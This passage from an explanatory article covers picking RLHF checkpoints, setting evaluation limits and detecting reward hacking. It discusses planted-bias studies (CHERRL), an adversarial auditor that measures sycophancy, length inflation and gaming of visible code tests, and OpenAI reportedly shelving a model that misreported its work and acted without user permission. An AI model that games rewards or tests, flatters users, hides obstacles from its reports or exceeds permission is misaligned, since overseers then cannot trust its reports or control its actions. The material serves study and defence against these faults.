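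Developers can correct for this by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts and reporting only the second result. If the win rate falls from 59% to 57%, nothing has gone wrong, since the first figure was probably too high. They should not respond by testing other checkpoints in turn until one does well, because they could again be choosing a checkpoint that scored well by luck.

Comparing fewer checkpoints and averaging the scores of neighbouring ones also helps. Quality usually changes gradually during training, so if a checkpoint scores 4 points above those saved just before and after it, the difference is more likely due to chance than to improvement.

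### Setting limits in advance

Before training starts, the developer should write down which losses are acceptable, because a developer who has seen an impressive win rate and has a launch date to meet can excuse almost any loss. In the invented run, the limits might be a 3-point rise in benign refusals, a 3-point fall in mathematics and a 30% increase in median length. Steps 200 and 400 meet these limits, while steps 600 and 800 exceed all three.

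The margin of error matters here as well. Suppose step 400 lost 40 of the 1,000 mathematics questions and gained 30. The fall is 1 point with a margin of 1.6, so the true loss could be as large as 2.6 points and is still probably within the limit. With only 200 questions and the same proportions, the margin would be 3.7 points and the loss could be as large as 4.7, so the developer would need more questions before accepting the checkpoint. Medical researchers call this kind of check a non-inferiority test, which has to show that any loss is smaller than the limit.

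Another option is to combine all the measurements into one weighted score. This simplifies the decision, but a large gain in chat can then hide a loss of factual recall, much as the average did for Olmo 3. Separate limits prevent this. However, a fall of 2.9 points then passes while one of 3.1 fails, so a result near a limit should lead to more testing before the decision.

### Scheduling by cost

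Measurements that need almost no computing can run continuously, and the expensive ones can wait until there is something to decide. The intervals below would suit a run of several hundred steps:

| When | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Every step | Proxy reward, KL divergence, length, truncation, formatting |
| Every 25 to 50 steps | Independent score, refusals and a short mathematics test |
| Every 200 steps | Full capability tests, judge win rate in both orders, slices |
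| Shortlisted checkpoints and one late checkpoint | Human win rate, expert checks of facts |

If a frequent measurement moves halfway to its limit, the developer should bring the next group of tests forward.

The invented run used 2,400 human comparisons on four trained checkpoints. Applying the limits first would have removed steps 600 and 800, so each of the other two could have had twice as many comparisons. But the human results at those later steps also showed how wrong the judge had become. About 200 comparisons at step 800 would have been enough to show this, because their 7-point margin of error is much smaller than the 23-point gap.

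### When a measurement becomes part of training

A developer who sees refusals and length rising will want to penalise them. The penalty may work, but training then also favours outputs that exploit errors in whatever measures refusals or length.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) describes an early method for building such limits into training. The reward combines several reward models, each covering a different aspect of quality. Beyond a certain score, each model stops being a useful guide. That threshold depends considerably on how the models' scores correlate, so a developer cannot simply test each model alone. The method trains the policy to keep each model's score within its useful range.

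*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single reward model. The developer first trains a policy without a KL penalty, scores it with a gold model and notes the proxy reward $\theta$ at which the gold score peaks. A second policy then has to reach that reward while staying close to the starting model. In simplified form, the objective is

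$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\mu}\ \ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) + \mu\,\big(\theta - \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\big).$$

The multiplier $\mu$ is a weight on the reward that adjusts automatically. It grows while the average reward is below $\theta$, which pushes the policy to score higher, and shrinks once the average reward is above $\theta$. With several reward models, each has its own target and multiplier, so nobody has to choose the weights by hand.

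The approach still needs a gold score and normally a whole run to find the targets, although Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a way to search for them during a single run. A target may not carry over to a new policy, which could reach the same reward with worse answers. But separate targets have an advantage over choosing one checkpoint for every task. *The Perfect Blend* argues that a uniform stopping point is impractical when a policy learns several tasks, because each task's reward model has its own flaws. For example, the policy's advice might still be improving at step 400, when its mathematics has already started getting worse.

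The same technique could hold benign refusals at 5%. Training would then depend on the refusal classifier, and the policy could meet the limit by replacing refusals with evasions that the classifier misses. The measured rate would stay at 5%, and only human labels or another independent test would reveal the change. A cap on length creates a similar problem, since the policy may leave out useful content to stay below it.

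Even an accurate measurement can make a poor reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained judge models to write critiques like those of human reviewers. On 49 hand-labelled examples, the most accurate automatic check was recall, the share of the human reviewer's points that a critique contained. It was right 93.9% of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the matching. They still trained on F1, which also accounts for how many of the model's own points match the reviewer's, partly because recall tended to cause reward hacking. A model can presumably raise its recall by listing as many criticisms as possible.

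Penalties can still be reasonable, but a developer who adds one should keep a separate measurement of the same behaviour that isn't used in training, ideally with different prompts and a different way of labelling answers.

### Testing detectors with planted biases

Developers can also use programs that search training logs for reward hacking. Such a detector is hard to test on an ordinary run, because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting the fault themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, the training reward is

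$$\text{proxy reward} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b.$$

An ordinary LLM judge gave the clean score. A second judge set $b$ to 1 if the answer contained a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a tone marked by blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout. The team planted each feature in two runs, using instruction-following prompts from VerInstruct and medical prompts from HealthBench, and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy.

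Six of the eight policies learned to exploit the planted bias. The policies trained with the tone bias on VerInstruct and the layout bias on HealthBench did not, perhaps because those features are rare in such answers and the policies seldom produced them by chance.

Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the step at which two signals, each averaged over five steps, had both reached a threshold. The first signal was the gap between proxy and clean scores, with thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, which correspond to roughly 16% to 24% of answers earning the bonus. The second was the share of the highest-scoring answers that contained the feature, with thresholds of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The reference step is the one that most of the 12 threshold combinations gave.

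They then gave several detectors the prompts, answers and logs without the clean scores. RHDA, their own detector, is a language-model agent that compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the exploit and narrows down when it began. A general coding agent, Claude Code running an Opus model, received the same logs. A simpler monitor read three answers, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table gives the step at which each one placed the start of hacking:

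| Planted bias | Reference step (range) | RHDA | Claude Code with Opus | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | Missed |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | Missed |
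| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |

RHDA was off by 20 steps on average and the coding agent by 46. The simple monitor missed half the cases, and giving it the proxy scores did not help. Hacking is apparently easier to recognise by comparing checkpoints than by reading answers one step at a time.

All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, so the results cannot show how often a detector would raise a false alarm in a run without hacking. Each run also had only one planted bias, with an on-or-off bonus, whereas a real scorer has many overlapping faults.

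The policy took more than 450 steps to start exploiting self-praise, so a clean first half doesn't justify measuring less often in the second. In the first 60 steps, self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, while the features that the policy exploited early were about as common in both, or slightly more common in good answers. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because training reinforces a feature that happens to accompany good answers even before the policy exploits it.

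CHERRL also shows that a developer who tracks only one benchmark can choose a damaged policy. After training on HealthBench with the self-praise bias, the policy scored 36.1 on that benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted bias. In the equivalent VerInstruct runs, the hacked policy scored 23.7 on IFBench, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without the bias. However, the hacked policy scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares general answers (10.5 compared with 8.5).

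### Four measurements side by side

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, report an unusually clear case of good win rates alongside bad behaviour. They trained models for three settings: sycophancy, measured by whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees; answer length; and code gaming, in which a model exploits visible tests instead of solving the problem. GPT-4o compared each trained model with the supervised model it started from. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

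| Measurement | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | PPO with auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Win rate, sycophancy setting | – | 62.3% | 62.8% | 71.8% |
| Average length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 157 |
| Win rate, length setting | – | 56.2% | 57.6% | 67.2% |
| Code gaming rate | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 18.4% |
| Held-out code tests passed | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 38.4% |
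| Win rate, code setting | – | 56.8% | 54.6% | 64.6% |

Ordinary PPO beat the supervised model in every setting, even though sycophancy doubled, answers more than doubled in length and code gaming became common. The share of held-out code tests passed also rose. Beigi and colleagues say elsewhere that true performance in the code setting collapsed below the supervised model's. This is hard to reconcile with the table unless the two results come from different measures or checkpoints.

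The last column shows their remedy. In a first stage, one policy, the hacker, learns to earn high rewards from a fixed reward model, while a small network called the auditor learns to recognise exploitative answers from the reward model's internal activations. The hacker also earns more if it evades the auditor, so both improve. To choose examples of exploitation, the team scores each of the hacker's answers with

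$$S = (1 - C)\,G.$$

$G$ measures how far the reward for the hacker's answer exceeds the reward for the answer people preferred, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ measures whether, in the reward model's activations, the hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does. If the rejected, preferred and hacker's answers score 1, 3 and 5, then $G$ is 1. If $C$ is 0.2, then $S$ is 0.8 and the hacker's answer is suspicious.

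In the second stage, a new policy trains on the proxy reward multiplied by $A^{\gamma}$, where $A$ is the auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine and $\gamma$ sets the strictness. When $\gamma$ is 2, an answer rated 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward and one rated 0.2 keeps 4%. (The rewards need to be positive, since shrinking a negative reward would help a bad answer.)

To test the auditor, the team took 500 genuine and 500 exploitative answers that all had high proxy rewards. The reward model gave the two groups almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34, and the auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. When its verdicts controlled the reward, the auditor misclassified 4% to 9% of answers, depending on the setting and type of error.

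The auditor was less accurate on unfamiliar exploits. Its AUC is the probability that it rates a random genuine answer above a random exploitative one, and guessing gives 0.5. When trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, an auditor scored 0.75 to 0.77, but transfers involving code gaming scored only 0.55 to 0.62. Training a hacker only on code gaming also raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, so a developer who finds one kind of hacking should test for others.

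The auditor is less useful as an independent check once it is part of the reward. Training it against a hacker should make it harder to fool, and the lower sycophancy and gaming rates suggest that it was not badly fooled here. But it learned what a genuine answer is mainly from answers that people preferred. As Beigi and colleagues acknowledge, it may therefore miss faults in the preference data, and only checks outside the reward model could reveal those.

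### Who may overrule good numbers

Someone has to decide what to do when most measurements are good and one is not, or when an experienced tester dislikes a checkpoint that passed every test. With the GPT-4o update, OpenAI gave more weight to positive results than to its testers' unease. In September 2026 it made the opposite decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

According to the Wall Street Journal report carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. It was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission.

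On 28 September, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping the model within the scope of a task and keeping it from giving up too quickly, and said that it had improved on the second. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report (Beaumont, 2026), also describes the model as more persistent. An average of all the model's results might well have favoured release.

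The decision is a useful precedent for choosing checkpoints because poor results on honesty and scope blocked a model that was more capable overall. However, it concerned a finished product, and these accounts do not attribute the two faults to reward-model optimisation. Formal testing supported the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, unlike the testers' concerns about GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. People outside the training team can therefore take part in the decision, but they still belong to the organisation that wants to release the model.

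Outsiders cannot check how OpenAI applied its standard, because Jain's public statement gave no scores or thresholds. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later. According to the system card quoted by thezvi, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The new model may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, but outsiders cannot tell without published limits.

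A sensible rule for a training run is that any experienced tester can pause a release if they describe the suspected fault precisely enough for the team to test it. Without that condition, vague doubts could delay every release, because a tester can always find something to dislike. Anyone who wants to approve a checkpoint that breaks a limit should have to give written reasons to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

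For example, a tester may suspect that a checkpoint hides problems when it reports on its work. The team can write 200 tasks with an unavoidable obstacle and count how often each checkpoint's reports mention it. If the previous checkpoint's reports mention it 90% of the time and the new one's 78%, the difference is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 7. In that case the tester was right, and the team can add the 200 tasks to its regular tests. If the two checkpoints do about equally well, the team can end the pause unless the tester can name another fault to test.
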